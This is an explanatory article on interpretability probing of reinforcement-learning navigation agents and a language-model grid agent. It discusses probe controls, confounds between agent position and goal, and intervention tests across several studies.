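# Probing deep reinforcement-learning agents for representations of their own state versus the environment

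## What a probe can show about an agent and its environment

Deep reinforcement learning uses a reward signal to train a neural network to choose actions. Inspecting the trained network's weights reveals little about which facts it tracks, so researchers commonly use probes to find out. They record the network's internal activations while the agent acts, then train a small separate model, the probe, to predict a chosen fact from those activations, leaving the network itself unchanged. The fact may concern the environment, such as where the walls or the goal are, or the agent, such as where it is, where it has been or what it will do next. The network may represent these two kinds of fact separately, or it may represent only combinations of them, such as the agent's distance from the goal. A high probe score is compatible with either case, so the choice of probe, data and comparisons matters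 a great deal.

### The agent and its boundary

At each time step, an agent receives information about its situation and picks an action. One step later, it receives a number, the reward, and is in a new situation. An episode is one run of this loop, such as one play of a game. The policy is the rule that turns what the agent receives into an action, or into probabilities over actions. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network computes the policy. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of the return G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The reward does not specify that the network should store a position or a route. If a probe finds such a variable, training may have produced it because it helped to earn reward, or it may be there for a less interesting reason.

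Agents seldom have access to all the relevant information. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) distinguishes the full state of the environment from the observation, the partial and possibly noisy summary that the agent receives. An agent can make up for missing information by combining its last few observations or by using a recurrent network, which carries a set of activations called the hidden state from one time step to the next. A recurrent agent has to store anything it must remember in this hidden state.

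Model-based agents plan with an explicit model of how the environment responds to actions. MuZero, for example, runs a tree search through such a model before it moves. Model-free agents have no such component, so if one represents its own future at all, the representation is somewhere in its ordinary activations, and a researcher has to search for it.

*Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats everything that the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment. That includes a robot's motors, linkages and sensors, and an animal's muscles and skeleton. Probing for a self needs a wider boundary around the agent, one that takes in the body and its history. The agent's own state then covers variables such as its position, heading, body configuration (including joint angles), past path and future actions, while environment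 state covers everything else, including walls, objects, goals and opponents.

### Kinds of own state

A position is defined only relative to a frame of reference. Research on animal navigation distinguishes egocentric frames, which centre on the body, from allocentric frames, which attach to the environment or to stable landmarks; *Navigating space and the developing mind* describes how animals convert between them. *Challenges for identifying the neural mechanisms that support spatial navigation* defines an object's egocentric distance as the length of the line from observer to object, and its egocentric direction as the angle between that line and the observer's heading. For an agent at position p with heading θ and a goal at g, the distance is |g − p| and the direction is the angle of (g − p) minus θ. Both quantities depend on the agent's own state and the environment's. The distance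 falls by two metres whether the agent walks two metres toward the goal or someone moves the goal two metres closer. An agent can navigate to the goal using only these two numbers, by turning until the direction is zero and walking until the distance is zero, without representing p, θ or g.

Body configuration includes joint angles and joint velocities. Simulated bodies and robots often receive these directly through proprioception, the sensing of one's own body, which makes probe results harder to interpret. The past path, by contrast, is usually not in the current observation. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025), decoders recovered past and future positions from the hidden state of model-free recurrent agents in a foraging task. The units carrying past and future positions overlapped, but the two groups diverged at longer time spans.

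A simulator can report the agent's current position, but the agent's action twenty steps from now depends on its policy. A different agent in the same situation would need different labels for its future actions, and so might the same agent after more training. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) study an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which it pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. They label every square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, or with NEVER if it will not step there again during the episode. They can assign these labels only after watching the whole episode, and the labels change as the agent moves. They also label each square with the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. This second label describes the environment's future, but it depends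 on the agent's own choices, so the agent's state and the environment's state are harder to separate for the future than for the present.

### Fitting and scoring a probe

*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes the general setup. A network f processes an input x, and f_l(x) denotes its activations at layer l. The probe takes f_l(x) and estimates some property z. To fit a probe on an agent, a researcher runs many episodes and stores the activations at each step with the true value of z. The researcher should fit the probe on some episodes and test it on the rest, rather than splitting the data by time step, because neighbouring steps are often nearly identical and a probe could score well by recalling them.

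A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of the activations. For a quantity such as position, it computes w·h + b, where h is the vector of activations, w is a vector of weights and b is a constant. The usual score is R², the share of the variable's variance that the probe explains. R² is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the mean. For a variable with separate classes, the probe has one weight vector per class and picks the class with the highest sum.

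Accuracy is misleading when one class dominates. In Sokoban, the agent never returns to most squares, so a probe that always predicts NEVER can have high accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 squares have that label and the other ten are split among the four directions. This probe is 90% accurate. The F1 score for a class is 2PR/(P + R), where precision P is the share of the probe's predictions of that class that are correct, and recall R is the share of the class's true cases that the probe finds. For NEVER, precision is 0.9 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.95. For each direction, F1 is zero. Macro F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, which is 0.19 here. Bush and colleagues report macro F1 for this reason.

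Recall alone can also mislead. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), probes on a language model moving through a grid world identified the agent's cell in 72 to 100% of cases, depending on the grid. But they also labelled several nearby cells as the agent, so they recovered only its approximate position.

### Decodable, separable, used

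A variable is decodable if a probe predicts it on held-out data better than the probe's controls do. It is separable if it has its own units, channels or directions, so that a researcher can change its representation without changing those of other variables. It is used if changing its representation changes the agent's behaviour in the predicted way. An agent has an explicit split between itself and the world when its own state and the environment's state are both decodable, separable from each other and used. In a weaker, implicit split, the agent behaves as if it distinguished itself from the world, but its activations contain only mixtures of the two states.

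Representations of the agent's own state and of the environment are easy to confuse, as a small example shows. In a corridor of eleven cells, numbered 0 to 10, an agent at cell p must reach a goal at cell g. Its network stores a single number, h = g − p, which is all it needs to choose a move. The agent steps right if h is positive, steps left if h is negative, and stops if h is zero.

Suppose the goal is at cell 10 in all of the probe's data. Then p = 10 − h, and a linear probe with weight −1 and constant 10 predicts the agent's position without error (R² = 1), even on held-out episodes.

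Now let p and g vary independently, each equally likely to be any of the eleven cells. Both have mean 5 and variance 10. The variance of h is then 20, and the covariance of p with h is −10, so the best linear probe is 5 − h/2. It explains (−10)² / (10 × 20) = ½ of the variance of p, and the typical error falls only from 3.2 to 2.2 cells. A bigger probe would not help. When h is 4, the agent is equally likely to be at any cell from 0 to 6, with the goal four cells further on. The guess with the smallest expected squared error is cell 3, which the linear probe already predicts. The same is true for every other value of h.

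A network that stores p in one unit and g in another passes both tests:

| What the network stores | R² for position, goal fixed | R² for position, goal varies independently |
|---|---|---|
| only h = g − p | 1 | 0.5 |
| p and g in separate units | 1 | 1 |

The score of 0.5 can also mislead. By symmetry, the probe for the goal scores 0.5 too, so a researcher who compared both scores with zero might report that the network partly encodes the agent and partly encodes the goal, when it encodes only their difference. Moving the goal around does not guarantee a fair test either. If p and g are independent, the score is Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(g)), which returns to 0.9 when the goal's variance is a ninth of the agent's. A negative correlation between p and g also raises the score. When the variances are equal and the correlation is ρ, the score is (1 − ρ)/2, so levels that tend to put the agent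 and the goal at opposite ends, with ρ = −0.8, again give 0.9.

The probe's data should therefore come from situations in which the agent's own state and the environment's state vary independently and over comparable ranges. The agent's own behaviour makes this difficult, because a competent agent spends the end of each episode close to the goal. Some researchers check for such effects by collecting extra data under random actions. Allchin (2026) does this in *When Does Reward Teach State?* with agents that must track a hidden automaton. Moving the goal can cause a different problem, because an agent trained with a fixed goal may respond in ways that have little to do with its normal operation. Belinkov noted in 2021 that the effect of a probing dataset's size and composition had received little study. The corridor example suggests that, for agents, this effect can decide the result.

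Separability distinguishes the two corridor networks more directly. With only h available, the probes for position and goal read the same number with opposite signs, so any edit that raises the decoded position by one cell lowers the decoded goal by one cell. With separate units for position and goal, a researcher can change one without changing the other. Separate edits are also possible when each unit combines the two variables. If one unit stores the sum p + g and another stores the difference g − p, a researcher can move the agent's represented position two cells to the right by adding 2 to the sum and subtracting 2 from the difference.

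### Controls on the probe

A probe may score well because of the agent's training, the network's architecture, the input or the probe itself. Each control rules out one of these explanations.

The untrained-network control applies the same kind of probe to a network with the same architecture but random weights. Random networks preserve a surprising amount of their input. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) used a linear probe to predict each word's part of speech from the layers of ELMo, a language model. The probe was 97.2% accurate on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but it also reached 96.3% on an untrained recurrent network that received the same initial word vectors. Without this control, a reader could wrongly credit language training with nearly all of the 97.2%.

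The observation baseline is a probe trained on the agent's raw input. Comparing it with the probe trained on the activations shows whether the network has made the variable easier to read than it was in the input. This comparison is especially important for probes of future actions. Sokoban is deterministic and the whole board is visible, so a capable probe might predict a likely route from the board alone. Bush and colleagues therefore train their baseline probes on the symbolic board.

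Control tasks measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Hewitt and Liang assigned each word a random part-of-speech tag and used the same tag wherever the word appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can only memorise them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Their linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with a hidden layer, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP's accuracy on random tags shows that it could have learned almost any labelling.

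An agent's position changes little from one step to the next, so random control labels drawn afresh at every step would be unrealistically hard to fit. *Refit the Probe* (2026) keeps each sequence of labels whole and shuffles the sequences among the inputs. On a parity task, the average control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes reached 0.9997 or better. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) assigns one random label to all states at the same place in a sequence, which exposes a probe that relies only on that place. A probe of an agent could similarly rely on the number of steps so far, which already predicts a good deal about the agent's position if every episode starts in the same corner.

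Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object to control tasks in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, arguing that random but consistent labels make a rather trivial task on which the best possible model is a pure memoriser. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), control accuracy fell substantially when the probes read a random network instead of the trained one, so the control score reflects the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity therefore seems safer for comparing probes on the same activations than for measuring what a network contains.

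Limiting a probe's size is another way to address this worry. When Hewitt and Liang cut the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.3% to 97.2%, while control accuracy fell from 92.8% to 80.6%. The smallest Sokoban probes have 160 parameters, one for each combination of 32 channels and five classes. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of how much information is present. Both positions are reasonable, because a large probe estimates whether the information exists anywhere in the activations, while a small one tests whether it is in a form the next layer could easily use. A linear probe can fail even when the information is present. In the grid world with the language-model agent, linear probes reconstructed the map with 39.1% accuracy in a setting where MLP probes did better.

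These controls matter most when the variable is part of the input. Suppose that a robot's observation x includes its joint angles and that the first layer computes h = Wx with random weights W. If the layer has at least as many units as x has entries, then almost any random W is invertible on its range, and a linear probe can recover every joint angle exactly without any training of the network. Later layers and non-linear units complicate the algebra, but by default we should still expect a probe to find a variable that the input supplies. A probe gives better evidence of learning when it recovers a variable that the current observation lacks and the agent must compute from its history, or when it clearly outperforms probes on both the untrained network and the raw input.

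### From decoding to use

Even a probe that passes all of these controls establishes only a correlation. The probe is trained separately from the agent, and probing does not test whether the agent's later layers use the information the probe decodes. The standard remedy is to intervene by changing activations or weights and observing the agent's behaviour.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether the language model BERT uses the information that a probe finds in it. Their method trains a linear probe for a property, deletes the directions that the probe relies on, and repeats until no new linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common class. A probe could tell with 85.1% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59.3% for guessing the most common class. Deleting that information did not reduce BERT's word-prediction accuracy,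 which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Deleting coarse part-of-speech information cut it from 94.1% to 61.9%, whereas deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 89.7%. The random deletion is a necessary control because any large enough deletion damages a network. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, so the null result applies only to the layer they edited.

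A probe can recover information that a network doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports on vision networks that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations at the objects' locations, but replacing those activations with ones from another image no longer affected the answer. In middle layers, the same replacement changed the answer even though probes recovered little about the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) distinguishes the features that a probe weights heavily from those that a language model's output is sensitive to. Removing features that mattered only to the probe changed the probe's reading but not the model's output, while removing features that mattered to both changed the output.

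Intervention can be quite a specific test for agents, because changing a representation of position or of a planned move should change the agent's action in a particular way. Bush and colleagues make intervention the last step of their procedure for this reason, though researchers disagree about what probes reveal about causes in Sokoban agents. In the corridor, suppose the agent stores its position p and its goal g in separate units. At cell 3 with its goal at cell 7, it steps right. If an experimenter overwrites the position unit with 9 and leaves the goal unit at 7, the agent should step left. If random edits of the same size turn it round just as often, the experiment gives no evidence that the agent acts on its position.

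## Navigation agents that are shown their surroundings

An agent that can see its target and a clear path to it can choose its next move from the current observation alone, so it may not need to track its position or how far it has travelled. Probes of such agents show which facts they encode anyway. The agents in this section include recurrent networks trained by reinforcement learning to move through simulated rooms, and a language model that reads a grid world as text.

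### iSEE: recurrent agents in simulated rooms

*What do navigation agents learn about their environment?* (Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues, 2022) introduced a probing method called iSEE and applied it to agents performing two tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of indoor rooms. In ObjectNav, the agent must find a given object, and it succeeds if the object is visible and within one metre. In PointNav, the agent must reach a given coordinate, and a position sensor reports the target's distance and direction at every step.

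In both tasks, an image encoder processes the camera view. A gated recurrent unit (GRU), a type of recurrent network, then receives the encoder's output and a description of the goal. The GRU has 512 hidden units, and the agent computes its action probabilities from a weighted sum of them. The probes read only these units.

Each agent came in two versions. One used ResNet18, an image-recognition network pretrained on photographs and then frozen. The other used a small five-layer encoder trained along with the agent. Their performance differed widely. Under SPL (success weighted by path length), a failed episode scores zero, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path. An agent that reaches its goal but walks twice the necessary distance scores 0.5.

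| Agent | Success rate | SPL |
|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav, ResNet18 encoder | 0.458 | 0.230 |
| ObjectNav, small encoder | 0.124 | 0.056 |
| PointNav, ResNet18 encoder | 0.925 | 0.755 |
| PointNav, small encoder | 0.878 | 0.712 |

The probes predicted four groups of variables:

- **The agent's displacement:** its distance and direction from its starting point.
- **The target:** its distance and direction from the agent and, in ObjectNav, whether it is visible and what share of the image it fills.
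- **Reachable places:** whether the agent could stand at each of 36 points around it, spaced every 30 degrees on three circles with radii of two, four and six grid steps.
- **Visited places:** whether the agent has already been at its current location, whether it has been there facing the same way, and whether its camera also had the same tilt.

Only the first and last groups describe the agent's own history. The target and reachability variables combine the agent's state with the room's.

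Agents that navigate well rarely collide with anything or revisit places, so their own episodes are poor data for probing. Dwivedi and colleagues therefore had a person walk through the rooms, deliberately bumping into things and revisiting places, and made every network follow the same paths. This gave 59 episodes (about 28,000 time steps) for fitting the probes and 42 episodes (about 20,000 time steps) in different rooms for testing them. A person's wandering also weakens the correlation between distance from the start and distance to the target, which would be very strong on a direct walk. However, the probes describe the networks' activations on paths that the agents would not have taken.

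Each probe was a series of gradient-boosted decision trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The probes can find non-linear relationships, and their score is the correlation between predicted and true values. As controls, Dwivedi and colleagues ran the same probes on networks with random weights. The control for the ResNet18 agents kept the trained image encoder and randomised only the GRU, so any difference from the trained agent comes from learning to navigate.

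Dwivedi and colleagues then used SHAP to find the units on which each probe relied. SHAP adds units to the probe's input in every possible order and averages how much each unit changes the prediction. Suppose a probe predicts a distance of 5 metres with no units, 3 with unit A, 4 with unit B, and 1 with both. Unit A lowers the prediction by 2 if it is added first and by 3 if it is added second, so its value is −2.5. Unit B's value is −1.5, and the two values add up to the total change of −4. To test whether the agent used the same units, they ablated them by fixing each at its average activity, then measured how well the agent navigated.

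### What the ObjectNav agent encoded

The ObjectNav agent with the ResNet18 encoder encoded the target, the reachable places and the visited places better than its random control and better than both networks with the small encoder. When predicting whether the point two grid steps straight ahead was reachable, the probe achieved a correlation of 0.45 and a ROC AUC of 0.75. An AUC of 0.75 means the probe ranks a random reachable case above a random blocked one 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is modest, since a correlation of 0.45 corresponds to only about a fifth of the variance. Predictions were best in front of the agent and worst behind it, as one would expect if the information came mostly from the camera.

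The probe predicted the agent's direction from its starting point about as well from the random control as from the trained network, and it predicted distance from the start only slightly better from the trained network. Collisions were also hardly more decodable from the trained network than from the controls. The agent thus carried some information about whether it had been somewhere before, but showed little sign of encoding how far it was from the start. This is reasonable for a search task, because avoiding a second look at the same place requires some memory of familiar places but not the distance back to the start.

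The ablations suggest that the agent used information about the target. SHAP had identified target units such as number 10, which was highly active when the target was visible, and reachability units such as number 402, which was highly active when something blocked the way ahead. Fixing ten target units reduced SPL far more than fixing 50 random units, which had no significant effect. Fixing more target units also reduced the success rate. Fixing the reachability units lowered SPL by less and raised the success rate. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the agent may have explored more without them, which would mean that these units affected its behaviour.

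### Distance from the start and distance to the target

The PointNav agents appear to give the opposite result. When the position sensor was on, a probe could predict their distance from the start, but it could not do so from the random controls. Dwivedi and colleagues then ablated the 50 units most relevant to this prediction in the agent with the small encoder. Its success rate and SPL fell almost to zero, and episodes ran to the 500-step limit. Ablating 50 random units or 50 reachability units had almost no effect.

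Six of the 50 units were also among the 50 most relevant to the distance to the target, and ablating those six alone drastically reduced performance. Dwivedi and colleagues conclude that the agent failed because it had lost the target distance. By the usual standard, the agent seems to represent its own progress and depend on it, but its failure may not be evidence of that dependence.

Let D be the distance from the start to the target, r the agent's current distance from the target, and a its distance from the start. The agent, the start and the target form a triangle, so a must lie between |D − r| and D + r. If D is 5 metres and r is 2 metres, a is between 3 and 7 metres. If the agent has walked straight towards the target, a is exactly 3 metres. The sensor gives r at every step, and its first reading is D. A probe could therefore estimate a fairly well from a network that kept the first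 reading and compared it with the current one, even if the network didn't track the agent's movement.

However, the target distance cannot be the whole explanation. Probes could decode it from the random networks, which also received the sensor's readings, but they could not decode the distance from the starting point. Training must have added information or put the readings in a form that was easier to decode.

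SHAP ranked unit 311 highest for distance from the start, even though the unit's activity barely changed across the test episodes (variance 4.9 × 10⁻⁹, standard deviation about 0.00007). Unit 406, the most relevant unit for target distance, ranked eleventh for distance from the start. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that the probe may combine a constant unit with units like 406, or that unit 311 may vary by amounts too small to see in their plots.

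Unit 311 must have varied at least slightly in the episodes used to fit the probe, because a unit that never varied could not help a decision tree. Trees only compare a unit with a threshold, so they can use a variation of 0.0001 as easily as a variation of 1. The agent's output layer is a weighted sum and would need an enormous weight to do the same. The variation could reflect the first sensor reading, or merely the number of steps so far, which tends to rise with distance from the start. In either case, the tree probe may have found a signal far too faint to affect the agent's choices. Fixing unit 311 at its average would also change it by almost nothing, so doing so is unlikely to have contributed to the collapse.

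The overlap of six units is close to what chance would produce, since two random selections of 50 units from 512 would share 50 × 50 / 512 units on average, or about five. The number alone is therefore poor evidence that the agent stores the two distances together. Which units overlap matters more. Dwivedi and colleagues describe the target representation in PointNav as very sparse, with about five of the 512 units carrying it. A random selection of 50 would include, on average, only half a unit from those five, which may be why random ablations did so little harm. The selection for distance from the start included unit 406.

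The results show that the agent used the target distance, and that distance from the start was decodable, though partly through units that also carried the target distance. They do not show that the agent had a separate record of its own progress, which could change while the target distance stayed the same, or that it acted on one. Ablating all 50 units cannot settle this, because it removed both kinds of information. A better comparison would leave the six shared units in place and ablate only the other 44.

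Moving the target would be another useful test. Suppose the agent has walked 3 metres straight toward a target and has 2 metres to go. The experimenter then changes the sensor's reading to 4 metres. If the agent keeps a separate record of its progress, the probe should still decode a distance of 3 metres from the start. If the probe was relying on D − r, with D still 5, its estimate would fall to 1 metre although the agent had not moved.

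Dwivedi and colleagues did manipulate the sensor in a cruder way. When they replaced its readings with noise, the probes could no longer decode the agent's distance or direction from the start. The agents had evidently not learned to estimate their own movement from the camera in a form that the probes could find. The noise did not simply wreck the hidden state, since reachability in front of the agent remained decodable. When they instead blanked out the image and kept the sensor, places behind the agent became easier to predict than places in front. A change in target distance from one step to the next implies that the agent has just moved, so the spot it came from must be reachable.

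The reachability results also show why the random controls are useful. With the sensor on, probes predicted reachability well in every direction, even from untrained PointNav networks. With the camera alone, training did not improve the prediction for the ResNet18 agent, so the image encoder already supplied enough information.

These networks also contain a good deal that nobody has identified. Dwivedi and colleagues ablated half of the units that were irrelevant to every variable the probes had found. In PointNav, success fell from 0.879 to 0.578 and SPL from 0.714 to 0.314, while the ObjectNav agent lost much less. The PointNav agent clearly relied on some of these units. Their method examines units one at a time, so it could have missed a variable spread across many of them.

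### Related confounds in other navigation agents

Some studies probe for a quantity that depends on both the agent and its goal. In image-goal navigation, the agent receives a picture of the place it must reach. *What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) froze visual encoders trained with navigation rewards, then trained probes to predict the translation and rotation between the agent's view and the goal image. A prediction counted as correct if it was within 2 metres and 20 degrees. This is a sensible measure of whether an encoder can guide the agent, but it cannot reveal a separate representation of the agent.

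An agent's path can also be a proxy for the walls around it. In *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, Li and Liu (2025) studied a recurrent agent that could see only the 3×3 cells around it in random 10×10 mazes. They trained it with an evolution strategy, which tries many altered copies of a network and shifts its weights toward those of the more successful copies. Each time the agent reached the goal, they returned it to the start but kept its hidden state, so it could use what it had learned on the next attempt.

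Li and Liu converted each path into a small greyscale image and looked for weighted sums of hidden units that correlated with weighted sums of pixels. The ten best pairs all had correlations above 0.8. But the obstacles largely determine which paths are short, so a hidden state that stored the obstacles and the goal could also correlate strongly with the path.

Their interventions have the same ambiguity. Giving the agent hidden states from its best route cut the typical time to settle on a successful path from about 250 steps to about 50, but those states could contain information about the walls as well as about the agent's route. The reported effects of removing the important dimensions are inconsistent. According to the introduction, disturbing them doubled path length and halved success, but the histograms in the results show a return to about 250 steps, the same as for an undisturbed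 agent.

### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* studies GPT-OSS-20B, an existing OpenAI language model that the researchers prompted to navigate but did not train on the task. Standard reinforcement-learning policies are trained with reward for the behaviour under study, so this agent is best treated as a comparison to them. The researchers suspect that models like this one learned to reason on problems such as mathematics and coding, and that this reasoning transfers poorly to mazes.

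At each step, the prompt contained the whole grid as text, including the agent, the goal and every wall, with one symbol per cell. The model wrote some reasoning, then chose to move up, down, left or right. Grids ranged from 7×7 to 15×15 and from completely open to maze-like. The share of optimal moves fell from 97.3% on the smallest grids to 78.7% on the largest, and from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes.

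The researchers took activations at the last few tokens of the prompt, before the model began reasoning, and again after it had finished. The probe receives these activations and the coordinates of one cell, and predicts what is in that cell. Repeating this for every cell produces a decoded map. The prompt contains enough information to locate everything perfectly, so the probe measures how much of the map the model has carried forward to those tokens.

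An MLP probe identified around 70% of cells correctly and reached 75.7% on 11×11 grids, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The researchers conclude that the model encodes its environment non-linearly, but the linear probe's design makes this doubtful. For each class, the linear probe computes the score w·h + ax + by + c, where h is the activation vector and x and y are the cell's coordinates. Because h is fixed for any one grid, the difference between the "open" and "agent" scores changes at a constant rate along a row. If "open" scores higher than "agent" in the cells on both sides of the agent, it must also score higher in the agent's own cell. This probe therefore cannot correctly label all three cells when the agent is between two open ones, however simply the model stores the agent's position.

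Predicting the agent's row and column directly from h would be a fairer test. The MLP had no clear advantage in the study's probes for distance to the goal, which did not have this problem. Its R² was 0.40 before reasoning and 0.36 after, compared with 0.42 and 0.47 for the linear probe, although its average error was slightly smaller.

The MLP probe found the goal's cell in 83 to 99% of cases, depending on grid size, slightly more reliably than it found the agent's. The blurring around the agent's cell also appeared around the goal's, and some of it may come from how the researchers trained the probe. A grid contains one agent and many open cells, so they repeated examples of the rarer classes until all classes were equally common. If there are 100 open cells for every agent cell, and the activations suggest a 2% chance that a certain cell holds the agent, rebalancing raises the odds of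 "agent" to about 2 to 1, and the probe labels the cell as the agent's.

Choosing only the most likely cell avoids this problem. By that measure, accuracy for both the agent and the goal declined steadily as the grids grew, but the average error stayed below two cells even on 15×15 grids, so their approximate positions could still be decoded. Recall was lower for walls than for the agent or the goal, and the researchers conclude that the model did not represent wall positions in detail. This is consistent with the model's poor performance in dense mazes, but does not establish that missing wall information caused it.

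To see whether the model acted on the decoded map, the researchers measured how many of its moves were optimal according to that map. The average was 82.5%. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded one. The researchers take this as a sign that many errors came from an inaccurate picture of the grid. However, any map that misplaces the agent or the goal will make some wrong moves look right, so the 57.9% needs to be compared with the result for randomly shifted maps. At every grid size, the moves were also optimal on the real grid at least as often as on the decoded map. On 7×7 grids, 97.3% were optimal on the real grid and 90.1% on the decoded map.

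### Planned moves and interventions on the language model

The researchers trained small transformer networks to predict the model's next ten moves from its activations. The probes predicted all ten at once, because predicting them one after another would have let a probe use its earlier guesses to make a plausible route. The best probe predicted the first move correctly in 41.5% of cases from activations before reasoning and 66.5% from activations after it, compared with 25% for random guessing. But the activations from before reasoning were better for predicting the first five moves together, with all five correct in 7.3% of cases, compared with about 0.1% for random guessing.

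Random guessing is a weak baseline because routes through a grid contain long straight stretches. A probe that decoded only the rough direction of the goal could predict "right" five times and often be correct. Showing that the model had stored a plan would require a comparison with such a probe, or with one trained directly on the grid. However, 66.5% probably understates what the model had determined by the end of its reasoning. The researchers note elsewhere that the probability of its chosen action approaches 1 by then, so much of that information must have been in places or forms that this probe could not read.

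Reasoning also made the map harder to decode. The MLP probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%, and it found the agent and the goal less often. The researchers suggest that the model shifts from representing the grid toward representing the next move. This is plausible because predictions of the first move improved, though the map could also have moved to tokens they did not probe.

The interventions did not confirm that the model used the decoded positions. The researchers created pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal and required different moves. They replaced activations from one grid with those from the other. Replacing them in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, even at the tokens where the probes had worked. Replacing them in all layers did change the move, but only at the tokens for the grid or at the token just before the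 action. In control pairs that required the same move, the chosen move never changed in 144 attempts.

Replacing every layer's activations at the grid tokens is almost the same as changing the grid in the prompt. The successful interventions therefore show that the model responds to the positions in its prompt, which its navigation had already shown. They do not isolate an internal variable for the agent's position that the model uses to choose a move.

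### What each agent leaves out

The agents differ most in what the probes could not find:

| Agent | Decoded facts about itself | Decoded facts about its surroundings | Weak or missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| ObjectNav | whether it had visited a place | target; clear floor ahead | distance and direction from the start; collisions |
| PointNav | distance from the start, entangled with target distance | target distance and direction; reachable places | visited places; collisions |
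| Language model | approximate cell; next move | approximate goal cell | exact positions of walls |

The tasks explain much of this pattern. The ObjectNav agent has to search, so it benefits from recognising places it has already checked. The PointNav agent receives a fresh distance and direction at every step and can do well without remembering its path. When only the sensor was on, visited places were slightly easier to decode from untrained PointNav networks than from trained ones, which suggests that training discarded information the agent did not need. The language model sees the entire grid at every step, so it does not need to remember its past positions. The researchers tried hiding parts of the grid so that memory would matter, but the model walked into walls and known dead ends, and they left that version for later work.

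Rich observations also seem to reduce the need for a stored map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) found no conclusive evidence that a map could be decoded from the memory of agents with a depth camera.

A missing variable matters more in a GRU than in the language model. The GRU's hidden state is the only route from past observations to the next action, so a fact truly absent from it cannot influence what the agent does later. The language model can return to the prompt whenever it produces a new token, so the walls may be hard to decode at the end of the prompt because the model can look them up when it needs them.

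## Navigation agents that sense only their own motion

Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent to cross unfamiliar houses in a simulator built from scans of real buildings. The agent's only sensor measures its position and heading relative to its starting point, without error. It cannot see or feel walls, so it has to learn about them by moving.

The agent's current position is a poor target for a probe because this sensor gives it to the network at every step. Distance from the start, which Dwivedi and colleagues decoded from a sighted agent, is a simple function of this agent's input. Probes are more informative when they target facts that no single observation contains: whether the agent has just hit something, where it was earlier, and how the rooms are laid out.

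### The task

The agent is a cylinder 0.2 metres wide. It can move forward 0.25 metres, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop, and it has 2,000 steps to stop within 0.2 metres of the goal. At each step it receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and heading, its previous action, and its distance from the goal if that is under 0.5 metres. It receives no information about the walls. The position p and the goal g are separate inputs, so the agent doesn't have to work out the distinction between them.

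The network is a three-layer LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that carries two vectors per layer from one step to the next. Each vector has 512 numbers, so the hidden state has 3,072 in total. The hidden state is empty at the start of each episode, so anything it contains about a house must come from the current journey.

During training, the agent earns reward when its shortest walkable route to the goal gets shorter, plus a bonus of 2.5 for stopping in the right place. This reward therefore depends on the true floor plan, but the agent does not receive the reward during testing. Wijmans and colleagues trained the agent in 483 scanned buildings and tested it on 1,008 episodes in 18 others.

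The blind agent reached the goal in 95.1% of these episodes, with an SPL of 62.9%. A sighted agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger set of buildings, succeeded about as often (94.0%) but took much shorter paths (SPL 83.0%). The Bug algorithm, which walks straight toward the goal and follows any wall it meets, had an SPL of only 46%, even when an oracle told it whether to follow each wall left or right.

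The blind agent also spent most of its time near walls. This wall-following depended on the houses being unfamiliar. When Wijmans and colleagues trained agents in a single building with fixed coordinates, the agents learned the shortest paths (SPL 99%), did not follow walls, and failed completely in other buildings. An agent trained in one building can store the layout in its weights, while an agent that faces a new house in every episode has to store whatever it learns about the layout in its hidden state.

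### Detecting collisions

The agent can infer a collision when a forward step moves it less than expected. An unobstructed step from position p with heading θ takes it to p + 0.25(cos θ, sin θ). A collision is a relation between the agent's body and a wall, and to detect one, the agent must compare its current position with its previous one, which it has to remember.

A linear probe on the hidden state predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had caused a collision. Wijmans and colleagues then retrained the probe with a penalty on large weights and kept only the ten units, out of 3,072, with the largest weights. Accuracy was still 96%. When they plotted the activity of these ten units in two dimensions, it formed four clusters, one for collisions, one for unobstructed forward moves and two for turns.

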